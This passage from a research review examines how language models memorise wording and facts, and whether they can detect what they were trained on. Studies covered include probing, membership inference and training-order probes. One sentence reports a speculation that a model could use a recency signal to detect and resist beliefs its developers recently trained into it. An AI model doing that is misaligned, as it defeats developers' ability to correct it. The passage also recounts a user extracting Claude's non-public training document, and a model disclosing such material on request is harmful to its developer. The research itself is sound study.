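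| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals about equally well, so the large differences must come from what they had learned before that. Quadrupling the second stage of training left the first copy at zero on the list form, "- Capital of X:". The earlier practice did not have to involve true facts about capitals. Practice on currencies gave an average of 94.4% across the list form and "The capital of X:", and practice with every country matched to the wrong capital gave 68.1%.

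Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal state at the last token before the answer. They gave the statements-only copy the list form and replaced this state with the one that the plain statement produces, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement cut accuracy on the plain statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. States taken from a sentence about a different country and from one about a currency worked almost as well. The model therefore had the fact but lacked a general signal for producing the answer.

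In another experiment, they shifted this state while the model was learning the new capitals, but not during the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, even though the training sentences were unchanged. A random shift raised it only to 10.0%.

These results make a model's failure to answer a question weak evidence that it has not learned the fact. They do not account for the biography results, though, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed even after practising the test questions about 50,000 other people. The difference may lie in the training text. Sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" have almost nothing except the country's name to tell them apart, so the model has to tie the answer to the name. A biography contains five other facts that also identify the person, so the model can tie the answer to those instead.

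These gaps may be smaller in current models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model with different earlier training, answered 60.3% of the list-form requests without practice or intervention.

### Looking for facts without wording

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built the *FictionalQA* dataset to measure how models learn exact wording and facts from the same texts. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a fact sheet for each, and then write 15 documents about each event in the style of news, social media, encyclopedias, company manuals and blogs. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036.

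The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on batches of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. They measured verbatim memorization by checking whether a model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document, and tested factual knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions.

Models trained on the fact sheets reached almost zero loss on them but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the varied documents improved more, long before the strongest models had memorized all the endings. These results may mean that models learn exact wording and facts separately, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety from that of repetition, because there were far fewer fact sheets and each was repeated much more often in training.

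A control undermines the evidence for factual learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the events and left out the rest.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model can't have learned facts about events left out of its training, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else. Part of it probably came from practice in recognizing implausible options. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, regardless of topic, and the model often chose it before training. Among the questions that the model got right only after training, it had originally chosen this option in 26% of those about the training events and 30% of those about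 the events left out.

Loss on new documents fell a little lower when the training documents covered every event than when some events were missing, which is a slight sign that the models learned something more specific. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly the general character of the documents and little, if anything, about individual facts. *FictionalQA* therefore gives better evidence that models can learn wording without facts than that they can learn facts without wording.

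### Three phases of learning a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that factual knowledge can be independent of a particular wording. They adapted the invented biographies so that none repeated, and for each person they set aside some sentence patterns for testing. If the training text said that someone "is a native of Shanghai," the test might say that the person was born there, a wording the model had never seen used for that person.

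They compared the model's loss on the tokens that state a fact with the lowest loss possible using only how common each answer is, without any information about individuals. If a dataset contained 100 equally common birthplaces, this baseline would be $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits per birthplace. A model with a lower loss on a new wording must have learned something about the person.

Training went through three phases:

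1. The model quickly learned which answers were common, and reached the level of the ideal model with no knowledge of individuals.
2. Its performance then stopped improving. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people, almost in proportion to their number.
3. The model began to connect people with their own details, and its accuracy rose.

Accuracy barely changed during the plateau, but the model increasingly attended to the tokens of the person's name when predicting a fact. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of a previously trained one. When those patterns came from after the first model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. This is probably because once attention links a fact to a name, errors in predicting the fact can correct the weights that process the name, whereas before that the corrections are spread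 over irrelevant words.

This may explain the effect of variety. If a fact appears in many settings, the name is the only part of the text that reliably predicts it, so training strengthens the link between the name and the fact. With a single fixed biography, many other words predict the fact equally well.

The models also started giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data just as their knowledge of people who were in it began to rise. When the models were then trained on new people, their knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Attention remained stable throughout, and the researchers reproduced the collapse in a small network without attention, so they concluded that new associations were overwriting old ones in the MLP layers.

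Zucchet and colleagues' experiment shows that factual knowledge can extend beyond the wording used in training. However, they did not test whether their models could recite training sentences, and some sentences may have recurred even though whole biographies did not. The experiment therefore does not rule out that the models also memorized exact wording.

### Counting what a model stores

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a model holds about a text without asking it to recite the text or answer questions. It treats the model as a way of compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text needs.

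They divide what a model knows about a text into a general part and a part specific to its training data. The general part is whatever a reference model, which stands in for the general pattern of language, could have predicted. The specific part, which they call unintended memorization, is the further saving that the trained model provides:

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x) \approx \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\ p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}.$$

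Suppose the invented sentence about the ferry clock at Tormouth is 25 tokens long in a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Encoding it without any knowledge of English would take $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits per token, or 275 bits. Suppose it takes 90 bits with a reference model that was not trained on the newsletter, and 30 with a model that was. Then general patterns account for 275 − 90 = 185 bits, 90 − 30 = 60 bits are specific to the training data, and the trained model still cannot predict the remaining 30.

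This division differs from the one between wording and facts, because the specific part can include both. A model can't infer from general knowledge of English that the clock is eleven minutes slow, so the bits that encode this fact belong to the specific part, along with those that encode the choice of words. A model that had learned the fact but not the sentence would still need somewhat fewer bits to encode the sentence. Facts that many documents state belong to the general part, because a good reference model will have learned them too.

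To find out how much a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. The models stored more as the dataset grew, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could hold about 5,100 of these sequences. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each weight raised the average stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

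The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels on small transformers and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per weight. Both numbers measure how much the models stored after training, not the most their weights could store.

Real text also has general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of web text and trained models on samples of different sizes. The models largely memorized samples small enough to fit within their capacity. Predictions on new text got worse as the information in the data approached capacity. Once the information exceeded capacity, predictions improved quickly and the models stored less about each training text. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store texts separately has to save space by using what the texts have in common.

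With the largest samples, the models reproduced the endings of training texts no more often than those of texts they had never seen, so general prediction could explain all the successful extractions. This agrees with *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, which reports that verbatim memorization usually needs substantial repetition.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3's 8B model could store about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. The 3.6-bit figure comes from tiny models and may not hold exactly for one this large, but even a tenfold error would leave too little to memorize an average passage. A model that recites a whole novel must be using far more than an average share of its capacity to store it.

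### How wording survives the rest of training

Eichin and colleagues, who stopped Pythia from reciting passages by deleting a few weights, also examined how those memories formed. They studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared memorized passages with control passages that the model had not memorized. Each set contained 32 repeated passages, which occurred more than five times in the training data, and 32 rare ones. They used the same 32-token test of memorization as Prashanth and colleagues, and excluded repetitive text and computer code, so most of the sample was ordinary English.

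They broke down each change in a passage's loss into contributions from the texts in a training step. If $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss on the passage and $u$ is the amount that training on one text subtracts from the weights, that text's contribution is

$$\text{change in loss} = -\,\|\Phi\| \cdot \|u\| \cdot \cos(\Phi, u).$$

The first factor, $\|\Phi\|$, is the sensitivity of the loss on the passage to changes in the weights. The second, $\|u\|$, is the size of the update. The third is alignment, which is positive when the update's direction helps the model predict the passage, negative when it hurts, and zero when $\Phi$ and $u$ are orthogonal.

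Suppose the sensitivity is 10 and every update has size 0.1. If the update from training on a passage has an alignment of 0.4 with that passage, it lowers the loss on the passage by 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If each later update from other texts has an alignment of −0.02, it raises the loss by 0.02, so 20 of them cancel the gain. If the later updates have zero alignment, the loss stays 0.4 lower.

The measurements in Pythia 1B roughly match these two cases. Training on a passage helped the model predict that passage more if it was memorized than if it was a control. Average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated memorized text, about 0.25 for rare memorized text and about 0.18 for both control groups. But from step 256 onward, training on the rest of the data made the model worse at predicting the repeated passages, and this effect grew until the end of training. The model kept forgetting their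 wording and needed further copies to relearn it. For rare memorized passages, alignment with other training stayed close to zero on average, so training on other texts hardly affected how well the model predicted them.

Most of this loss happened in the lowest layers, where the memorized passages were also most sensitive. The loss was weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they memorize more.

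Memorization also began very early. Loss on the repeated memorized passages diverged from loss on the controls by step 256, and loss on the rare ones did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for over 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the figure for the controls. The model was learning basic grammar over the same period, so at least in Pythia, learning general English and memorizing particular passages overlapped.

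Eichin and colleagues tested whether these factors helped predict which of the 128 passages the finished model would memorize. At step 10,000, predictions from the loss alone were 84.4% accurate, and adding the factors raised accuracy to 90.6%. The gain was larger in the 6.9B model, from 77.3% to 88.3%.

However, the updates were simulated. The public releases of Pythia include snapshots of the weights but not everything needed to recreate the original training steps. At each snapshot, the researchers inserted their passages into a batch of other training text and calculated an approximate update. The results therefore estimate what training on a passage would have done at that point. The explanation for rare text also warrants caution, because many supposedly rare passages are variants of common ones. Similar texts elsewhere in the training data could have reinforced the model's memory of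 them, and one simulated batch would probably not show this effect.

Facts fade in a similar way. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier research in which models learned invented facts through many small updates during training, then gradually lost them unless the facts appeared again. Zucchet and colleagues' models lost old facts when they learned facts about new people. The need for repetition therefore doesn't distinguish memory for wording from memory for facts.

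How much a model forgets may depend on how it learns later material. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated copies of a single statement or varied examples.

| How the model learned the first fact | Retained after ten facts taught by repetition | Retained after ten facts taught by varied examples |
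|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The form of the first fact made almost no difference, but varied training on later facts preserved about five times as much of it as repeating a fixed sentence did. This may be because repetition teaches the model to respond to many prompts with that sentence's pattern, which would block retrieval of the first fact without erasing it. Jang and colleagues' method of replacing the state before the answer could test this.

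### From rote pairs to usable facts

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that learning something by rote can greatly help a model use it later, which suggests that exact wording and usable facts are not entirely separate. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as mothers and their children or books and their authors, and trained models on the pairs joined by a meaningless token. One example is "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross," which does not indicate that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother.

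After 20 passes through the pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete them, but only 36% of its answers to ordinary questions contained the correct name. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the pairs, using a single meaningful prompt for each relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on ten new wordings for each relation rose to 76%, and it reached 91% with ten training prompts instead of one. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the fine-tuning was in English.

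More rote learning led to better answers later. The table shows the results for authors, again after fine-tuning on half of the pairs with one prompt.

| Passes of rote learning | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new prompts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Between six and ten passes, accuracy on new prompts rose even though rote recall was already perfect. After ten or more passes, fine-tuning on one pair with one prompt was enough for about 75% accuracy on new wordings.

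Wu and colleagues think the fine-tuning gives the token a meaning. After fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the model's internal state for a name followed by the token and its state for related prompts rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50. When the researchers trained the model on pairs of names with no token between them, it could not make the same transition.

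Later training can even teach the model a false relation between memorized names. In another test, the model learned 100 mother-and-child pairs, and the researchers then trained it on sentences claiming abuse in 50 of them. The model extended the claim to the other 50 pairs but still answered questions about mothers correctly. The rote stage had stored which names belonged together, and later training determined what the model could say about them.

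The scoring overstates the transfer, because it counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 tokens. After one pass of fine-tuning, the model assigned the right name an average probability of only 17% on new wordings. Accuracy also improved less on harder questions. It reached 26% on reversed questions about mothers, even though the fine-tuning included some reversed examples. On questions that combined two facts, it rose from 14% to 36% after 20 passes of rote learning, whereas a model with both facts in its context window scored 95%.

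### Two stages or two outcomes

The rote pairs show that memorizing a fixed string can be the first stage of usable knowledge, but not that it always is. Allen-Zhu and Li's models recited whole biographies but never learned to answer most questions about them, despite extensive practice with questions. The two results are consistent if recall depends on the cue that the model associates with the answer. In "Gene Finley [X]," the name is the only distinctive cue, so the model can retrieve the answer when a later question contains the name. In a single fixed biography, the cue can be all the preceding text, so the name alone may not be enough.

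Rote learning is also not always necessary, since Zucchet and colleagues' models learned facts without ever seeing the same biography twice. Their models acquired knowledge of individuals only after a plateau, whereas Pythia began memorizing passages within the first 1% of training in Eichin and colleagues' study. These results do not establish that models learn wording before facts, because the two studies used different models and texts, and neither measured both kinds of learning.

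The evidence best supports the view that models learn exact wording and facts through the same process. Training strengthens whatever cues predict the next token. When a passage is repeated exactly, a long run of its words can become a sufficient cue, but when a fact appears in varied wording, the name and the relation remain the reliable cues. On this account, wording and facts are separable without needing separate mechanisms, and one can help with the other when they share a cue.

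A direct test would need to follow both kinds of learning in the same passages:

1. Train one model on repeated, identical documents about invented events until it can recite them but not answer questions about them. Train a second model for equally long on documents about other events.
2. Make a copy of the first model and remove its ability to recite the documents.
3. Give all three models the same varied documents about the first set of events, and measure recitation and answers after every few steps.
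4. Ask the questions in forms that the models have already practised on other facts, and include events that none of them has met, to detect the kind of general improvement that misled *FictionalQA*'s multiple-choice test.

If wording is an early stage of factual knowledge, the model that can recite the documents should learn their facts faster than the second model, and the copy should lose most of that advantage. If wording and facts are learned separately, all three should learn at about the same rate. Removing the memorized wording is the hard part, because an edit that only suppresses recitation could leave the useful associations in place. Memorization sinks might avoid this problem because they collect much of the repeated wording in neurons that researchers can delete.

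## Whether models can recognize what they were trained on

Reciting a passage and answering questions about it both show what a model learned in training. Neither shows that the model can recognize the passage as part of its training data. Studies that bear on recognition ask very different amounts of the model, and their evidence falls into five levels:

1. Outside detection: someone who can read the model's probabilities can tell whether its training data included a text.
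2. Internal signal: a probe can read from the model's activations whether, or when, training included the text.
3. Taught report: the model itself gives this information about new texts, after fine-tuning on examples with the right answers.
4. Untaught report: the model gives the information without any such fine-tuning.
5. Episode report: the model correctly describes one particular training episode, for example when it happened, and could not have worked out the answer from the text.

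In outside detection, and when a probe reads an internal signal, the researcher's program does the recognizing. It uses traces that training left in the model, much as a detective uses a footprint to infer that someone passed and roughly how long ago, but leaving such traces is not the same as remembering. Only an episode report would count as episodic memory under the behavioural definition, and the experiments so far have not produced one.

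### One document, seen once

Membership inference means using a model's outputs to work out whether a text was in its training data. It is easy to test this badly. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OLMo-Detect* that several benchmarks compare texts from before 2017 with texts from after 2023. A program can tell those apart by topic and style without using the model's outputs.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with an experiment that comes unusually close to isolating a single training episode. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the Allen Institute for AI's training of OLMo 2 1B, with the same starting weights and data order, but changed about 0.2% of the chunks of text. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific preprints, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question site StackExchange,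 with each pair matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The institute's own model, which had neither document inserted, served as a nearly identical comparison.

Let $\ell_M(d)$ be the average log-probability per token that model $M$ gives document $d$. The gain of a document is the difference between the new model and its twin, and the effect of training is the average difference in gain within the $N$ pairs:

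$$\tau(d) = \ell_{\text{new}}(d) - \ell_{\text{twin}}(d), \qquad \hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_i^{\text{in}}) - \tau(d_i^{\text{out}})\big].$$

For 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, a single exposure had an average effect of 0.0221. This makes each token about 2.2% more probable, so a probability of 50% would rise to about 51.1%.

Training on some preprints also made it easier for the model to predict preprints that were not in the training data. Those preprints gained 0.0421, nearly twice the additional 0.0232 that a preprint gained from being in the training data itself. If an easily predicted text seems familiar to a model, that familiarity may come more from training on similar texts than from training on that particular text.

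Banaei and colleagues then tried to identify individual documents. Comparison with the twin ranks a random trained document above a random untrained one about 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.767), compared with 50% for guessing. Showing that a developer used a particular document also requires keeping false accusations rare, so the table shows how many trained documents the comparison detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the untrained ones. The standardized version adjusts the comparison token by token.

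| Comparison with the twin | One threshold for all sources | A threshold for each source |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Standardized | 8.8% | 31.4% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data. With a detection rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test would correctly flag about four documents and wrongly flag 99. In practice, investigators don't have an exactly matched comparison model, and methods that used no comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance (0.5).

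Pooling documents makes detection much easier. With only 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that training had included one document from each pair. The effect also grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies of a document in training, and the test began to detect most preprints somewhere between four and eight copies.

The effect of a single exposure also fades. Documents introduced during the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Eichin and colleagues estimated that other training hardly affects the rare passages a model memorizes. However, they chose passages that the finished model could recite, and those are presumably the ones that had faded least.

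Other recent studies also found that detection is possible but weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many reference models. It succeeded on models of up to a billion weights, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, after carefully matching texts the models had been trained on with texts they had not. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best methods beat guessing.

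### Traces of training order

A model's outputs also contain information about when in training it was trained on particular texts. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this tendency to try to give developers a way to prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. A palimpsest is a parchment that scribes have erased and written over. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, illustrates the idea with a manuscript whose layers of Syriac text are visible to varying degrees.

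Their test takes a sample of training texts $x^i$, with positions $t_i$ in the training order, and computes

$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log\frac{\mu(x^i)}{\mu_0(x^i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right).$$

Here $\mu(x^i)$ is the probability that the suspect model gives the text, and $\mu_0(x^i)$ is the probability from an unrelated model. The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so an independent model should not tend to give later texts higher probabilities.

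The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Detecting them takes many texts, because chance correlations shrink as the sample grows. A correlation of 0.01 is only about 0.1 standard deviations from what chance predicts in a sample of 100 texts, but about 10 standard deviations away in a sample of a million. In tests on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

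The method also showed an error in the documentation of one widely used Pythia model. The documentation describes the training data as free of duplicates, but the order of the model's probabilities matched the version of the data that still contained them.

This is strong evidence that training order has a detectable effect on the model. But the correlations are so low that the probability the model assigns to any one text is almost useless for estimating when it was trained on that text.

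### A recency signal inside the model

The order in which a model saw its training data is much easier to recover from its activations than from its output probabilities, at least in a model trained for the purpose. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on data in an order they controlled. They took a database of 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a unique invented one, such as "sjdhf", so that nothing from the model's original training could help. They wrote four questions with answers about each person, such as when that person was born and what that person did. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, going through each group's questions five times.

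To test the model, they asked about each name in a question format that was not in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?" They recorded the model's activations before it answered and averaged them for each group. They then drew a line through the averages for the first and last groups and measured where the other four averages fell along it. All six averages fell in the exact order of training.

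The line was defined by the difference between the first and last groups, so those two had to lie apart on it. The four middle groups fell in the right order, which the definition does not guarantee. A line defined by only the fifth and sixth groups also put all the earlier groups in the right order. The direction was similar in separate runs with different invented names and differently worded questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that this direction already existed in the model before they fine-tuned it.

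Averages can differ even when individuals are hard to tell apart, so the researchers also trained probes to classify individual names. They trained each probe on 80% of the people in two groups and tested it on the rest. A probe for the first and last groups was right more than 90% of the time. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish, especially early ones. The probes had not been trained on the test names, so they must have used something that people from the same stage had in common.

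Probes were only 50% accurate when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, when it had received no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. These results are what one would expect if the signal comes from training order. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was about 85%. It did not depend on repetition. In a version with more natural names, the probes did equally well when every training example was different and the model trained on each only once.

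### Recency, strength and mixed training

The signal for when the model learned about a person could reflect the first exposure, the latest exposure or something in between. To find out, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh stage that retrained the model on one of the earlier groups. That group moved to the most recent end of the line, so the signal cannot be a record of first exposure. Sometimes the groups after it also shifted, and their order reversed.

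The amount of training also mattered. When one stage went through its data 15 times instead of five, its group moved further towards the recent end. In a comparison of seen and unseen groups, names the model had not yet been trained on lay at the opposite end. A position on this line therefore reflects both how recently and how much the model trained on something. This resembles familiarity, which either recent or repeated exposure can strengthen.

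After the six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on all the groups together, 30 times over. A signal that reflected only recency should then have vanished, because every group had now come up equally recently. The accuracy of new probes trained to distinguish the first and last groups did fall, from over 90% to about 63%, but then it stayed fairly level. With the more natural names, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. The researchers suggest that the distinction persisted because it did no harm and nothing in the training pushed the model to remove it.

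A simpler explanation for the effect is that models are more confident about recent material, and the probe detects that confidence. To test this, the researchers computed 13 statistics for each example in a model with two training stages. Six described the model's activations, including their overall size, and seven described its predictions, including how uncertain they were. For each set of statistics, the researchers discarded examples until both stages had the same distribution of values, then trained new probes on the rest. At eight of the last ten token positions, the new probes did about as well as probes trained on an equally small random sample. Accuracy fell at most positions when examples were matched on how confident and varied the model's possible continuations were, but only by several percentage points.

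*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a post responding to the paper, suggests a more specific version of the same explanation. It reports that the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B contain a fairly good linear record of how strongly the model had predicted the current token. If the model predicts recent material better, that record might account for the probe's success. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues had also matched examples on how well the model predicted the preceding tokens, which made almost no difference at most positions. Confidence is probably part of the signal but unlikely to be all of it, although matching can control only for the statistics the researchers computed.

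The main figures have stayed about the same across versions of the work. An early workshop version, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reported 90% accuracy for a model with only two training stages, and the later conference version of *Fresh in memory* has the same main results as the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper did not settle what underlies the signal. In his 2026 slides, also titled *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov mentions a further study of the mechanism.

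### The person and the exact question

In the main experiment, the model learned everything about a given person in the same stage. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting when the person's name had last come up, even if the model kept no trace of a particular training example. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these two possibilities. They included every person in two stages but used different questions in each, so the model might learn a person's birth date in the first stage and their occupation in the second. The probe then had to identify which stage had contained the exact question, which it could not do from the name alone.

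It was right only about 60% of the time, or about 600 times in 1,000 cases, when guessing would give 500. For the stage of a person, 90% accuracy would mean 900 correct answers. After mixed training, the signal for exact questions disappeared, while the signal for people survived all 30 passes.

This contrast is the paper's most important result for the question of episodic memory. An exact question is much closer to a training episode than a person is, yet the model kept only a faint, temporary trace of it. The lasting signal concerns a name and everything the model had learned about it, which is more like knowing that one has recently read about someone than remembering a particular article. Even the 60% figure does not measure recall of a single occasion, because the model was trained on each question five times.

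### Reports that models learn to give

A probe shows that activations contain information, but the model might be unable to use it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore took a model with two training stages and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. They fine-tuned it on 80% of the aliases, and it answered correctly for 79.8% of the rest.

The fine-tuning did not tell the model when it had learned about the test names, so it must have used a difference that was already there. The model was taught to make these reports, but they are genuine and show that its own computations can use the recency signal. They do not show that the model used the signal before it was taught to, and the researchers do not claim that it did. Krasheninnikov's 2025 summary, also titled *Fresh in memory*, speculates that a model could use the signal to detect and resist beliefs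 that developers had recently trained into it, but the researchers did not test this.

The answer A or B also covers 8,000 people at once. It is harder for a model to name the document that a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues made an early attempt to teach this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for one about people with the surnames Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents with their identifiers. Then they used only half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions and cite the source.

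When the model correctly answered a question about the other half, its first choice of document was also correct 47.3% of the time. Identifiers made of surnames give the model a hint, because the question contains the person's surname, but the figure was still 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers. The researchers restricted the model to identifiers that existed, but with 100,000 documents to choose from, 39.8% is still far above chance.

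The model learned to cite documents when the identifier followed every sentence. A single identifier at the beginning or end worked poorly unless the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This is the expected result if the model learns the identifier as one more fact. Citing it correctly meets a loose definition of source memory, but the identifier contains no information about the training episode, and ordinary training text rarely includes one after every sentence.

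### Counting diary entries

A third kind of taught report concerns how many texts on a topic a model was trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented diaries for 1,000 to 64,000 people. Each person wrote one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and a few details, such as the time of day. The researchers tested models by asking them to recall all of a person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry without error and then stopped.

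The researchers trained the models on all the diaries and on 90% of the instructions with their answers, and used the remaining people for validation and testing. Small models often recalled a random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models trained on enough diaries usually stopped at the right place. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million weights gave perfect answers for 91.94% of the test people. Its accuracy did not fall as the number of entries grew.

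The numbered headings offer the model an easier route than searching its memory, although its behavior looks like a person going through their memories of Tom's diary until there are no more. If the entries for Tom run from 1 to 5, the model can learn that "Tom's Diary Entry 5" exists and that no sixth entry does. From the practice answers, it then learns to begin at 1, follow the numbers and stop at the last. It would be using a fact about Tom, comparable to knowing that Beethoven wrote nine symphonies. When the researchers prompted two of the model families with the second entry, the models continued with the third, which fits this account.

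The models still had to combine entries, since no single document states how many there are for a test person. All the models did better when the researchers merged each diary into one document. But the models also went through the training data repeatedly to memorize it, and a correct answer included each entry only once. They were therefore counting different documents rather than training episodes. A version without numbers in the headings, where some entries appear three times and others once, could test whether a model can also report how often it was trained on each entry.

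### Reports that nobody taught

People usually ask a chatbot about its training without first teaching it how to answer. Research on answers given without such teaching has mostly examined what models say about their own behaviour rather than their training texts, but its methods are useful for both. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, counting three of them twice (with and without step-by-step reasoning), to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They compared each model's predictions with its measured behaviour and with predictions that required no self-knowledge from the model.

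| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact test questions | +0.35 |

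The correlation of +0.24 between models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The models did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' answers were better predictors still. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear advantage. Models did predict less harmful behaviour when the question said "you" than when it asked about AI agents in general.

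Claims about training texts need the same control. A model that says its training data included *Hamlet* is almost certainly right, as any other large model would be, but anyone could guess that. Its answers would be evidence of recognition only if they matched its own training data better than they matched another model's.

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a long text about the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had trained Claude on such a document, which staff had nicknamed the "soul document". The reproduction is good evidence of memorization, because the text was not public and Claude could hardly have guessed it at length. It is much weaker evidence that Claude could recognize the text as part of its training, because the document discusses Claude and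 Anthropic's plans for it, and a model that recites it can infer its purpose from the content. Testing recognition would require giving Claude passages from the document alongside equally plausible drafts that Anthropic never used, and asking which ones were in its training.

### A test for recollection

Even success on that test might reflect only familiarity. A single quantity that rises with each exposure and then fades would be enough to tell old passages from new ones, and it could also support rough judgements of recency. Recollection would require details of a particular occasion, which such a quantity does not contain. The re-exposure experiment suggests a way to test whether a model has more than familiarity, because a model with only one recency signal should lose track of an earlier exposure once a later one has replaced it.

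Researchers could run the test as follows:

1. Write a large number of invented texts that contain no dates or sources, and assign each at random to two of six training stages.
2. Repeat the earlier texts more often, so that the model predicts all of them equally well by the end and the strength of a memory gives no clue to its age.
3. Teach the model to name both stages for some of the texts, then ask about the others.
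4. Train a second model on the same texts with a different random assignment, and ask it the same questions.

There are 15 possible pairs of stages, so random guessing would be right one time in 15. A model that knew only the later stage could be right a third of the time. There are five possible later stages, and if the model picked one earlier stage to guess for each, it would get five of the 15 pairs right. Accuracy well above a third would require information about both stages. If the two models gave different answers about the same text, and each was right about its own history, the answers could not have come from the text.

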